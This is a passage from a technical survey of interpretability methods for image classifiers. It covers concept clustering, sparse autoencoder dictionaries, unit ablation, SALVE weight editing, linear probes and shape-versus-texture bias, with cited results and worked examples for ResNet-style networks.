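*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared single units with directions from these methods, from a sparse autoencoder and from independent component analysis. It rated each direction by how similar its five top-activating images were according to LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on another neural network. K-means did best, with a mean score of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. It also scored higher than the single units with 128, 256 or 512 directions.

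These results come from the 256-unit first stage of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Klindt and colleagues chose an early stage because LPIPS agreed best with human judgements there, with an AUC of up to 0.71. In another test, a program predicted which of two images would activate a unit or direction more strongly. Directions were easier to predict than units, but the advantage was largest when the program compared colours and smallest when it compared class labels. The result may therefore be weak evidence about the last layer of an ImageNet network, where many concepts resemble classes. Clustering is also designed to group images with similar activations, which should favour it in a test of whether the top images look alike.

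### Following concepts from layer to layer

Clustering can also show how concepts in one layer contribute to those in the next. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, introduced a method that draws a network's concepts for one class as a graph. It takes 50 photographs of the class and works as follows:

1. **Regions.** Starting with the last chosen layer, the method groups the positions of each activation map into regions with similar activations. It divides these regions further in each earlier layer.
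2. **Concepts.** It blanks out everything outside a region, runs the picture through the network again and averages the layer's maps. K-means sorts the results into 25 clusters, and the method drops the small ones. Each remaining cluster is a concept.
3. **Links.** For a concept in an earlier layer, a linear classifier learns to separate its regions from random images, which gives a direction. The method then checks whether a small step in that direction would bring the regions of a later concept closer to that concept's centre. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which it would.

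The method discards links whose strength doesn't differ significantly from 0.5, using 20 sets of random images as a comparison. To check the concepts, Kowal and colleagues weakened one concept in each of four layers of several networks. Accuracy on the class fell faster than when they weakened random directions by the same amount, so the network's output depends on the discovered directions.

The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome* reports an average of 10.4 concepts per class in stage 1 of an ImageNet ResNet-50, 8.0 in stage 2, 5.1 in stage 3 and 3.0 in stage 4. Links from the last stage to the class score had an average strength of 0.92. The convolutional networks typically ended with one concept for the object and one for its background. The counts depend on the initial 25 clusters and on the rule for dropping small ones, so their decline is more informative than their exact values.

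For the class "jay", the method found four concepts in the last layer of a GoogLeNet (another convolutional network). Two were backgrounds, one was blue jays and one was other kinds of jay. The label "jay" does not distinguish blue jays from other jays, so this network's late features still contain differences that the labels don't require. But the method finds its regions before the network averages each map over the image, so separate regions for an object and its background do not show that the two remain separate in the averaged features.

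The only ResNet18 in this work was trained on CUB, a data set of bird photographs, to recognise bird species. The supplement shows its graph for one class, the indigo bunting. Concepts for branches and the colour blue appear in stages 1 and 2. Concepts for branches, backgrounds and bird heads in stage 3 contribute to concepts for whole birds in stage 4. The colour and the branches are unlabelled, but one graph can't show how common such concepts are in ResNet18. This graph is also not from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet.

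### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns many directions at once and describes each activation vector with only a few of them. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, write the basic version as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|.

Here x is the activation vector, and the encoder turns it into z, a list of numbers with one for each dictionary entry. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, and the decoder adds them up, weighted by z, to produce x̂, an approximation of x. The first term of the loss L penalises errors in x̂, and the second penalises large values in z, driving most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer values active but makes the approximation worse.

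FALCON's three DINO units can illustrate this with invented responses in which morels and corals share unit 763:

| Photograph | Unit 763 | Unit 1927 | Unit 1007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coral | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rocket | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An encoder can separate the three concepts with

z_morel = ReLU(x_763 + x_1927 − 1)

z_coral = ReLU(x_763 + x_1007 − 1)

z_rocket = ReLU(x_1927 − x_763).

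The three values are 1, 0 and 0 for the morel; 0, 1 and 0 for the coral; and 0, 0 and 1 for the rocket. If the decoder's directions are the rows of the table, it rebuilds every photograph exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the loss for each is 0.1. A dictionary that copied the three units would also rebuild the photographs exactly, but it would have two active entries for both the morel and the coral, so the loss for each of these would be 0.2. The penalty therefore favours one entry per concept over one entry per unit.

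The comparison needs a correction because halving an entry of z and doubling its direction leaves x̂ unchanged but halves the penalty, so the network could avoid the penalty by learning very long directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, solves this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. The morel's direction (1, 1, 0) has a length of about 1.41, which raises its loss to 0.14, still less than 0.2.

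Concepts can interfere with each other in this dictionary. Suppose a photograph shows both a morel and a coral, and their responses add to (2, 1, 1). The encoder then gives both concepts a value of 2 instead of 1, and the decoder returns (4, 2, 2). The encoder can also miss faint concepts. For example, a morel with half the usual response, (0.5, 0.5, 0), activates no entry.

In practice, dictionaries usually have many more entries than the layer has units. Olson and colleagues used 8, 16 and 32 times as many, which for ResNet18's 512 features would mean 4,096 to 16,384 entries. They also tested a variant called TopK, which fixes the number of active entries by keeping only the k largest entries of z. In a convolutional layer, each position in the grid has its own activation vector. Gorton trained autoencoders on early layers of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, using vectors from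 ten positions in each ImageNet photograph.

### Dictionaries for the last features of a ResNet

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 averaged features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet18. The network has the same architecture as the ImageNet ResNet18 but was trained further on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The encoder has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative.

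To find the entries that matter for a class, Flovik averaged each entry over the photographs of that class and picked the entries whose averages were furthest from zero. Most classes had one dominant entry. For a photograph of a golf ball, the strongest entry responded to the whole ball, the next to its dimpled surface, and two others to parts of the golf club. Another entry responded to tower-like shapes in churches and petrol pumps. Flovik also used the dictionary to edit the classifier's weights.

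The entries for dimples, clubs and towers have no labels of their own, so this ResNet18 represents more than its ten classes. But neural collapse would lead us to expect one dominant entry per class, since 512 features are more than enough to represent ten class means separately. In a network with 1,000 classes, the classes have to share features more. Flovik also tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found that classes shared more of the dominant entries.

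Olson and colleagues trained dictionaries on the final features of a ResNet that had learned from ImageNet alone. The ResNet's accuracy was 80.14%, about ten points higher than PyTorch's ResNet18, so it was a different network. They fitted a linear classifier to the dictionary entries instead of the original features, and did the same for two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2 (an image encoder trained without class labels).

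| Network | ImageNet accuracy, original features | ImageNet accuracy, dictionary | Sketches, original features | Sketches, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.23% | 83.84% | 62.18% | 63.38% |
| CLIP | 79.67% | 81.85% | 53.50% | 53.83% |
| ResNet | 80.14% | 78.28% | 28.75% | 25.37% |

The sketches are pencil drawings of the same 1,000 classes. Only the ResNet got worse on both sets of pictures. Olson and colleagues suspect that its features are too specific to ImageNet. The drop may also have a simpler cause, which is that the ResNet's features already served a linear classifier for these 1,000 classes during training, so a dictionary has little to add and can lose information. But accuracy does not measure whether the entries are interpretable, and a dictionary that lost two points could still be easier to interpret than the original units.

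None of these studies trained a dictionary on the penultimate layer of the ImageNet ResNet18, so it is uncertain whether one would have an entry for "dog", or whether it would have separate entries for the tanks and bears that activate unit 176.

### Comparing dictionaries with units and random directions

Olson and colleagues also tested whether dictionary entries match broader categories than the ImageNet classes. For each entry, they found the narrowest WordNet category that contains all the classes that activate it. The entry's ontological coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that category that activate it. An entry active on 59 of the 118 domestic dog breeds and on nothing else would have a coverage of 0.5. If one cat class also activated it, the category would have to include cats, and the coverage would fall.

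They compared entries with raw units and random directions in all 40 layers of DINOv2:

| Directions | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Dictionary entries | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

If raw units had reached a coverage of 0.99 as often as dictionary entries, about 60 would have done so. Clearly fewer did, but fewer than one dictionary entry in a thousand reached this level either. An entry that responds to a single class automatically has a coverage of 1, so the measure is less informative about broad concepts. However, Olson and colleagues found 90 entries in layer 36 with full coverage of several classes, including entries for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. Raw units are also at a disadvantage because directions that are inactive on most classes score higher, and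 the autoencoder's training encourages this inactivity.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the usual measures of dictionary quality agree with one another. The hypothesis is that a network's activations are sums of a few directions, each corresponding to a concept people can understand. If so, a good dictionary should have few active entries and nearly perpendicular directions. But a dictionary could meet both conditions and still contain directions that mean nothing to people.

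To measure meaning more directly, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the autointerpretability score, a test from research on language models. They divide each image into 16 patches, and the model LLaVA describes each patch. A language model receives the descriptions for five images that strongly activate an entry, along with the entry's response to each patch, and proposes a concept. It then uses this concept to predict the entry's responses to the patches of ten other images, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

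Researchers trained three kinds of dictionary on patches from three transformers (DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP), using three sets of images. Overlap is the largest cosine between two directions in the dictionary, and the monosemanticity score measures the similarity among the images that activate an entry. The results for DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes show how much the measures disagree.

| Dictionary | Active entries | Variance explained | Overlap | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
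|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (ReLU) | 50% | 93% | 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 92% | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 98% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.43 |

Matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time to explain what the earlier picks left out, had the best autointerpretability score and the worst monosemanticity score. Across all 27 combinations, neither score correlated strongly with any other measure. Dictionaries with fewer active entries tended to have more overlap between their directions, contrary to the hypothesis. Every dictionary explained at least 89% of the variance, but autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so accurate reconstruction does not show that a dictionary's entries are understandable.

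A small survey supports the new score. On 14 images, the language model's scores and human participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the patch descriptions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the predictions depend on the descriptions. Low scores can still come from poor descriptions, because a sixteenth of a photograph often shows little that LLaVA can name.

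These dictionaries may also not have tested the hypothesis well. In the basic version, about half of the entries were active on a typical patch, which is hardly sparse, and a concept spread over thousands of active entries would be difficult to recognise. The main comparison is also between dictionaries, without scores for the raw units, so a score of 0.28 could be better or worse than that of DINOv2's own units. The experiments include no convolutional network.

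## Changing the network to test what its features do

A unit can match a concept without affecting any prediction, as with the invented snow unit, which had the same weight for every class. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and measure how the output changes. The simplest change is ablation, which sets the feature to zero.

### Removing one unit from the penultimate layer

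The classifier's formula gives the exact effect of ablating a penultimate unit. The score of class c contains the term w_ci·h_i, so setting feature i to zero changes the score by

Δz_c = −w_ci·h_i.

The lead of one class a over another class b changes by −(w_ai − w_bi)·h_i.

Suppose a unit responds to thick fur and has a value of 2 on a photograph of a Siberian husky. The husky and the malamute share this feature, while the unit's weight for "snowmobile" is zero. In the last column, the unit's value is set to 0.5, its average over all photographs, instead of zero.

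| Class | Weight | Original score | Score with unit at 0 | Score with unit at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Malamute | 1.2 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Snowmobile | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With only these three classes, zeroing the unit lowers the probability of "Siberian husky" from 0.69 to 0.30 and raises that of "snowmobile" from 0.06 to 0.50. "Siberian husky" remains more probable than "malamute", so the unit matters for telling sled dogs from snowmobiles but much less for telling the two breeds apart. If the unit is set to the average value instead of zero, the prediction stays "Siberian husky". Whether a unit counts as necessary can therefore depend on the value that replaces it.

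No such formula exists for lower layers, where a change passes through further filters and ReLUs, so researchers have to run the altered network. Setting only a block's last filter to zero does not empty the channel, because the skip connection still adds the block's input to it.

### Small losses overall, large losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or Places. Most of their detailed results come from the AlexNet trained on Places, which has 365 scene classes. One unit in that network's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 points on "bedroom". Overall accuracy can hide such losses because a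 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

More than half of the units in that layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Removing the ten most important units for a class, chosen one after another, lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. Removing units with high class selectivity, which respond much more to one class than to the others, tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class but less overall.

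The largest of 365 drops will be fairly large by chance alone, so it helps to compare removing single units with removing random directions. In stage 4 of a ResNet18, as in AlexNet, removing single units caused larger drops in the worst-affected class than removing random directions. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether this ResNet18 was trained on ImageNet or Places. The figures for AlexNet may overstate the effect in a ResNet18, which uses batch normalisation to rescale the responses after every convolution. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, single units carried less information about particular classes.

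### Redundant units and unfamiliar features

A network may use a concept even if ablating one unit that responds to it has little effect, because other units may provide the same evidence. Suppose a class's score is 3 higher than the next-highest score, and two units that respond to fur each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing either unit reduces the lead to 1 and leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both puts the class 1 behind, so the prediction changes. This can happen even in the penultimate layer, where the units' effects on the scores add up.

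A large effect can also mislead. Zero is a common value for many units, but the training data may contain no photograph that produces every other sign of a husky while leaving the fur unit at zero. Setting that unit to zero then gives the classifier an unfamiliar combination of features, which may itself cause some of the damage. Using the unit's average value reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an average response to fur can be just as unusual for a husky.

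Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn the unit. It removes the unit from a network whose other weights developed alongside it, and a network trained differently might not have needed it.

### Training for or against class-specific units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this last problem by changing how specific units become during training. They measured a unit's class selectivity with the index

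SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is the unit's mean response to the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its mean response to the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit with a mean of 3 for one class and 1 for the others has an index of 0.5. An index of 0 means the same average for every class, and 1 means that the unit responds to a single class.

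Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and repeated each setting with 20 random starts. The training loss was cross-entropy minus α times the mean index, averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so training rewards selectivity when α is positive and penalises it when α is negative. For each index in the table, the third column gives the ratio μ_max/μ_rest for a unit with that index.

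| α | Mean index | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 2.1 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| 5 | not given | not given | about 25% |

A moderate penalty on selectivity raised accuracy by about two points, and selectivity could fall to a third of its usual level before accuracy dropped below that of ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 with only a two-point loss in accuracy.

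The network might have reduced the penalty by moving class information from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. Stronger penalties generally lowered this maximum too, so the network had not merely moved the information into combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. This makes sense, because the linear classifier needs combinations of units that distinguish the classes.

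The results suggest that a ResNet18 needs class-specific directions in its penultimate features, but not units that each respond mainly to one class. This fits the theory, since cross-entropy gives the same loss for many mixtures of the same features. An ordinary network may still use its class-specific units. The bed unit in AlexNet mattered for recognising bedrooms, even if a differently trained network could have recognised them without such a unit.

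The index also measures something narrower than whether a unit has a meaning. A unit that responded only to dogs, and equally to all 118 dog breeds in ImageNet, would have an index of 0.79, although it isn't specific to any breed. A unit that detected snow would have an index of 0 if snow were equally common in every class. A penalty on class selectivity could therefore suppress a general dog unit without affecting a snow unit.

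### Removing units by their descriptions

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe units throughout the ImageNet ResNet18, sorted the units by properties of their descriptions, and removed them 2% at a time. Removing units described with many adjectives or prepositions lowered accuracy faster than removing units in random order. Removing units whose descriptions joined very different words, such as "animals" and "vehicles", lowered it more slowly.

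Depth in the network could explain part of this. Descriptions with adjectives were most common in early layers, while those with dissimilar words were most common in late layers. An early unit feeds into everything after it, so removing it may do more damage regardless of its description.

Hernandez and colleagues also examined a unit in the last stage whose description mentions both animals and vehicles. The unit has large weights for the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network predicted "amphibian". In ImageNet, this class means an amphibious vehicle, so the prediction is much more reasonable than they supposed. They took the class to mean an animal and considered the prediction a surprising mistake. Pasting in an object also changes the activations of many other units, so the test does not isolate the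 effect of this one.

Their experiment with misleading text provides better evidence. They trained a ResNet18 from random weights on 10 ImageNet classes with 1,000 photographs each. Half the training photographs had the correct class name written in the top left corner. Every test photograph had a randomly chosen class name there, which was usually wrong. The paper reports using 100 test photographs per class from ImageNet's validation set, although that set has only 50 per class.

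The network partly learned to read the labels instead of recognising the objects. Its accuracy was 69.9% on data without the misleading text and 58.8% on data with it. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined with the words "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues removed each of these units separately to see how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation photographs, then removed them cumulatively, starting with the unit whose removal had reduced accuracy least.

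Removing 13 text units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points, to 63.7%, recovering a little under half of the 11.1 points lost to the text. Selecting from all units with the same ranking, but without the descriptions, raised accuracy by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped find units that made the network sensitive to text, even though MILAN's descriptions of units in the ImageNet ResNet18 scored poorly on the CoSy test.

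The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic because Hernandez and colleagues chose the number of units by looking at the test results. If they had used only the validation photographs, they would have removed eight units and gained 3.1 points. Text was also an unusually easy clue in this experiment because it matched the correct label whenever it appeared in training. Text is a less reliable clue in the full ImageNet data set, so removing text units from a network trained on it might have a much smaller effect.

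### SALVE: editing the classifier with a dictionary

SALVE removes a direction taken from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary rather than a unit chosen by its description. Flovik fine-tuned the ResNet18 on Imagenette, replacing its 1,000-class classifier with a ten-class one and training for ten more epochs. All the results therefore concern this fine-tuned network, not the original ImageNet ResNet18. The main edits target a class's dominant dictionary entry.

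Flovik checked the entries in two ways. The first, activation maximisation, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to increase an entry's response. For the dominant golf ball entry, this produced round objects with a golf ball's texture. The second, Grad-FAM, uses gradients to mark the regions of a photograph that most affect an entry. Both checks indicate what drives an entry, but testing its effect on the prediction requires an intervention.

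To weaken an entry, SALVE permanently changes the weights of the classifier:

w′_ci = w_ci · max(0, 1 − α|d_i|),

where d_i is the value for unit i in the entry's direction and α is the strength of the edit. A plus sign in place of the minus strengthens the entry. The factor is the same for every class, so weakening an entry has exactly the same effect as multiplying each feature h_i by max(0, 1 − α|d_i|). SALVE is therefore a partial ablation of several units at once.

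Suppose an entry has the direction (0.5, 0.25, 0), and the three units contribute 4, 2 and −1 to the score for "church". With α = 2, the first unit's factor is 0, the second's is 0.5 and the third's is 1. The contributions become 0, 1 and −1, so the score falls from 5 to 0, ignoring the constant b_c. Flovik calls the smallest α that brings a photograph's score to zero its critical suppression threshold. As long as no factor has been cut off at zero, it equals

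α_crit = Σ_i w_ci·h_i / Σ_i |d_i|·w_ci·h_i,

which is 5/2.5 = 2 in the example. A lower threshold means that the score depends more on units in the entry's direction. In Flovik's ResNet18, the thresholds agreed well with the value of α at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%.

Weakening the dominant entry for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. The method also worked for those classes. Flovik also tested a photograph with both a church and a golf ball. The network originally predicted "church", but weakening the church entry or strengthening the golf ball entry changed the prediction to "golf ball".

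These results confirm that the edits affect the intended classes, but disabling one of ten distinct classes is an easy test. Setting the classifier's weights for "church" to large negative values would have the same result without any dictionary. Flovik found similar results from a direct weight edit based on a single photograph and from adding a dictionary direction to the features each time the network runs. A comparison with equally strong edits in random directions would better test whether the dictionary entries themselves matter.

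The entry for tower-like shapes responds to both churches and petrol pumps. Weakening it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, perhaps because churches have other recognisable features, such as steeples and stained glass. It also slightly increased accuracy on chain saws. Strengthening the entry raised accuracy on petrol pumps and lowered it on chain saws. The entry's top-activating images alone would not have shown which of the two classes depended on it, or that it counted against chain saws.

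Because SALVE scales whole units, it also weakens any other concept those units carry. With a large enough α, it silences every unit with a nonzero value in the direction. This may be why Flovik found more damage to other classes at high α in a ResNet18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where the classes share more features.

Ten autoencoders with different random starts learned different dictionaries, but weakening their dominant church entries had nearly identical effects. The results depended more on how the network had been trained. Flovik could suppress every class almost completely after fine-tuning the network with 8 to 16 photographs per training step, but only some classes after fine-tuning with 64 to 128. Since the network's training affects the outcome this much even on Imagenette, the method's success there is weak evidence about PyTorch's 1,000-class network.

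### Removing a single dictionary entry

A more precise test would remove only the entry's own contribution to the features and, unlike SALVE, leave the rest of each unit's response in place. If an entry has value a and direction d, removing it from the penultimate features changes the score of class c by −a·(w_c·d).

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested this kind of removal in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. Sharma fine-tuned the network from ImageNet-trained weights to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. The sparse autoencoder had 8,192 entries for the 768 channels of the last stage, and each of the 49 positions had its own set of values.

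Sharma chose eight entries with recognisable subjects, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For the 50 image patches that activated each entry most, Sharma compared zeroing the entry with blurring the matching part of the photograph. Sharma measured the effects of zeroing against features rebuilt by the autoencoder, so they exclude any damage from imperfect rebuilding.

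| Change | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the selected one | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around a random one | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Zero the entry at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Zero a random entry at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

Zeroing an entry had a measurable effect but never changed a prediction. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over many entries and positions. The dictionary may also contribute to this spread, because one visual part can be divided among several of its 8,192 entries. Zeroing a whole group of related entries would help distinguish between these explanations.

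The blurring results show that the selected regions matter, but they don't show that the chosen entries are the reason. A 3 × 3 block covers 18% of the picture and usually contains much more than a wheel or a window. The selected patches also show parts of the aircraft, while some random patches probably show sky.

Removing many entries at once has a much larger effect. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) set the most active dictionary entries to zero in the CLIP image encoder ViT-B/32, or reversed their signs. Both changes sharply reduced the encoder's accuracy at matching images to class names. But the most active entries make up much of the image's features, so this result is weak evidence about whether each entry has the meaning its label suggests.

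A stricter test would check that removing an entry affects the concept in its label and little else. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes measuring this with ablation specificity when the true features are known. Ablation specificity is the drop in the target feature divided by the average change in the others. If the target drops by 0.8 and the others change by 0.1 on average, the specificity is 8. A value near 1 means that the removal affects the target about as much as the other features, even if the entry correlates perfectly with the concept.

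An intervention can also test what makes an entry respond. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied dictionaries for the CLIP image encoder ViT-L/14. One entry responded most strongly on a patch of empty floor, but its response depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues estimated which patches contributed most to an entry's response and added them one by one to a blank image. This restored the response better than adding the patches where the entry was most active. In layer 22, about 14% of the 100 entries they inspected were most active somewhere other than at their apparent cause. Assuming that an entry responds to whatever is where it is most active can also be a mistake in stage 4 of a ResNet18, where every position can draw on most of the photograph.

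## What can be read from the features besides the class

Ablation can miss information that the features contain but that hardly affects the output. Linear probes can find such information, but they need labelled examples of each property. Newer methods such as Text-to-Concept compare the features with written phrases, so researchers can look for properties that nobody has labelled.

### Linear probes and their controls

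A linear probe for water on the penultimate features computes

p = σ(a + v_1·h_1 + … + v_512·h_512).

Here p is the estimated probability that the photograph shows water, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Fitting adjusts the constant a and the weights v_1 to v_512 using labelled photographs, while the network stays fixed. Only accuracy on photographs not used for fitting is informative, because 513 adjustable numbers can usually fit any labels for 513 photographs perfectly.

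A probe's high accuracy on new photographs doesn't prove that training taught the network about water. A picture's average colour is a weighted sum of its pixels, so a probe on the 150,528 raw pixel values might detect a blue lake without any network. The features of an untrained network with random filters also keep much of the information in the picture. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network's features shows how much the trained features add.

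Random labels measure how well a probe can do without any real property. Suppose a coin toss marks each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes or leaves it unmarked, and a probe has to separate photographs of marked classes from the rest. If the features had collapsed completely, each class would be a single point. For 1,000 points in 512 dimensions with no special arrangement, the share of all possible markings that a linear probe can separate without error is

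2^(−999) · Σ_{k=0}^{512} (999 choose k) ≈ 0.79.

A probe that separates dogs from everything else is weak evidence that the network groups dogs together, because a probe could also separate most arbitrary groups of classes. Fitting the probe on some breeds and testing it on others would be a stricter test.

A probe can also seem to detect a property that merely correlates with the class. Suppose 90 of 100 duck photographs show water, compared with 5 of 100 hen photographs. A probe that can only tell ducks from hens would predict water for every duck and for no hen. It would be right about 90 ducks and 95 hens, an accuracy of 92.5%, without any information about water. On the ducks alone, it would give every photograph the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. Testing within one class therefore shows whether the probe detects water or only the class.

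Even if a probe passes this test, the network may not use water to predict the class. As with the hypothetical snow unit, water could change every class score by about the same amount, which would leave the prediction unchanged.

### Properties that training strengthens or weakens

Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), avoided such correlations by using synthetic images. In one set, each image combined a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained networks to classify one of these properties, and the other two did not predict the label. They then tested how accurately they could decode each property from the trained network and from an untrained one.

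In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, training made the labelled property easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at its maximum in the untrained network. The other properties became harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance. In AlexNet, they were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer, and accuracy fell with each layer after it. Accuracy fell similarly in the untrained AlexNet, so the later layers lose some of this information even without training.

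If the ImageNet ResNet18 behaves the same way, its penultimate features should contain weakened but readable information about properties that don't help to predict the class. This would also fit the incomplete neural collapse of networks trained on ImageNet. But few properties of real photographs are unrelated to the label. For example, water helps to recognise ducks, so training on ImageNet may strengthen information about water.

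### Colours, objects and parts in a ResNet-50

*Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (Chyung, Tsang and Liu, 2019) fitted linear probes to all four stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The probes covered the roughly 200 concepts with at least 1,000 examples in Broden, the annotated collection used by Network Dissection. Each probe used equal numbers of images with and without its concept, so chance accuracy was 50%.

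Probes on stage 3 had the highest average accuracy, 84.4%. Colours were generally the easiest concepts to read in every stage. In stage 3, the five best probes were all for colours, and "sky", "building" and "head" also scored well. Chyung and colleagues did not test an untrained network or raw pixels, controls that matter most for colour. Concepts with more examples also tended to score higher, which may have helped the colours. Accuracy was lower in stage 4, which suggests that the last stage loses information about some concepts, as it did in the synthetic experiments. However, Chyung and colleagues compressed the activations before fitting the probes, which may not have affected all stages equally.

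They also retrained the classifier of this ResNet-50 to recognise flowers, dogs, cars and people, leaving the other layers unchanged. A small decision tree that received only the probes' yes-or-no outputs matched the network's prediction for 91% of photographs. In the tree, a wheel indicated a car, and an eyebrow without a wheel indicated a person. A probe for eyebrows may respond to something else that distinguishes people from flowers, dogs and cars, so the match doesn't show that the network detects eyebrows.

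These experiments did not test position or pose. Averaging each channel over the image discards an object's position, so a probe on the penultimate features could detect position only if the stage 4 channels responded differently to, for example, dogs on the left and dogs on the right. Training with random crops and horizontal flips probably discourages such differences, because a photograph keeps its label when the dog moves or faces the other way. Whether a dog is sitting or standing may be easier to read, since neither cropping nor flipping removes that information.

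### Shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), tested which of two properties decides the prediction. They used pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. People mostly chose the shape ("knife"), while networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture ("elephant"). The shape bias is

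shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured it on 1,200 of these pictures. They trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, changing only how they cropped and altered the training photographs, except that the last network in the table also trained three times as long.

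| Training photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (standard) | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Central crops | 16.3% | 41.1% | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops with altered colours, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same with larger crops, more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

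With the same labels and architecture, the shape bias ranged from 19.5% to 62.2%. A random crop can cut off much of an object's outline while leaving its texture intact, which makes texture the more reliable clue. In separate experiments with images of large letters made of small letters, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Convolutional networks can therefore learn shape, and their bias toward texture comes largely from the training data. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the labels may also contribute, because distinguishing similarly shaped dog breeds could force a network to rely on texture.

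The ImageNet ResNet18 is probably biased towards texture too, since all four architectures in the study were when trained with standard crops. Their shape bias ranged from 11.2% for VGG16 to 28.2% for AlexNet, so the ResNet-50 value may not carry over exactly to ResNet18. The test is also rather artificial. For about 40% of the pictures, the standard ResNet-50's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture, and the shape bias excludes these pictures.

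A network with a low shape bias can still represent shape in its features. Hermann and colleagues could extract more shape information from the later layers of an ImageNet-trained network than its classifications reflected, so the classifier uses less of this information than it could.

### Text-to-Concept: a phrase as a direction

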